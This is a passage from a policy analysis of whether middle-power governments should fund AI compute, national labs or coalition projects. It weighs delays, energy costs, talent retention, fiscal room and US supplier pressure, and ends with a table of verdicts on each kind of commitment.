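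Specialising doesn't always require public ownership. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund paid $6 billion for JSR, which makes light-sensitive chemicals for chip factories. Christoph notes that ownership added little bargaining power, because Japan could already restrict exports of those chemicals and had done so against South Korea in 2019. By May 2026 the fund was considering a sale.

Delays reduce the value of a data centre more than expensive power does. European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, according to Nandlall. In the Carnegie model, doubling the electricity price lowers the value of an American site by about 4%. An 18-month delay, which is how much later a German site would start than an American one, lowers it by about 8%. A country with expensive power can therefore gain more by shortening its grid queue than by subsidising electricity. France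 has both low prices and sites ready to connect, which have attracted private money, including a first phase worth €45 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. It therefore has little reason to spend taxpayers' money on the buildings.

Keeping skilled people is cheaper for a government that can commission work from an existing lab, as France can with Mistral and Canada with Cohere. A country without a lab must first pay to build a team, and Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead designer can delay a leading model by months or years. Such a country will usually learn more by adapting open models, as Singapore did.

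Fiscal room determines how large a loss a country can bear, but it doesn't improve the odds of success. Germany or the Emirates could absorb a failed £10 billion project more easily than Britain, whose budget is tight. They should still compare the project with waiting, which in the worked example is worth more than twice as much.

Exposure to supplier pressure is a reason to keep a fallback model and enough chips to run it. But it can also make large national projects less attractive, because they need new American chips every few years, which gives Washington another way to apply pressure. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft US letter that would tell countries joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, not to join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with US expectations. The draft may never be sent, and its main target appears to be a Chinese-led organisation.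 Even so, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for defence and would have to take such a demand seriously before joining a coalition lab.

The table gives the verdict on each commitment for a typical middle power, except in the row on the Gulf.

| Commitment | Strongest condition | Weakest condition | Verdict in December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research compute, such as Isambard-AI | The loss is capped | The chance won't be there later | Sound for machines that existing users would fill | Users leave when they have to pay |
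| EU gigafactories | The loss is capped | Moving early raises the country's share | Not yet made | Companies sign binding orders that depend on the public one |
| Canada's guarantees | The chance won't be there later | The loss is capped | Depends on terms not yet published | A low ceiling, with builders taking the first loss |
| Computing for export in the Gulf | The loss is affordable | Moving early raises the country's share | Plausible for the Emirates, not for most countries | The US refuses new chips, or attacks resume |
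| Shares in a national lab | The chance won't be there later at a similar price | Moving early raises the country's share | Weak as a purely financial stake | A veto over takeovers or guaranteed access in a crisis |
| Coalition frontier lab | No cheaper step would do, if access closes | The loss is capped | Fails for now | A long cut-off from all leading models while chip sales continue |
| Buying and adapting models | The loss is capped | Moving early raises the country's share | The default that other commitments have to beat | Every leading supplier is cut off and open models are far behind |
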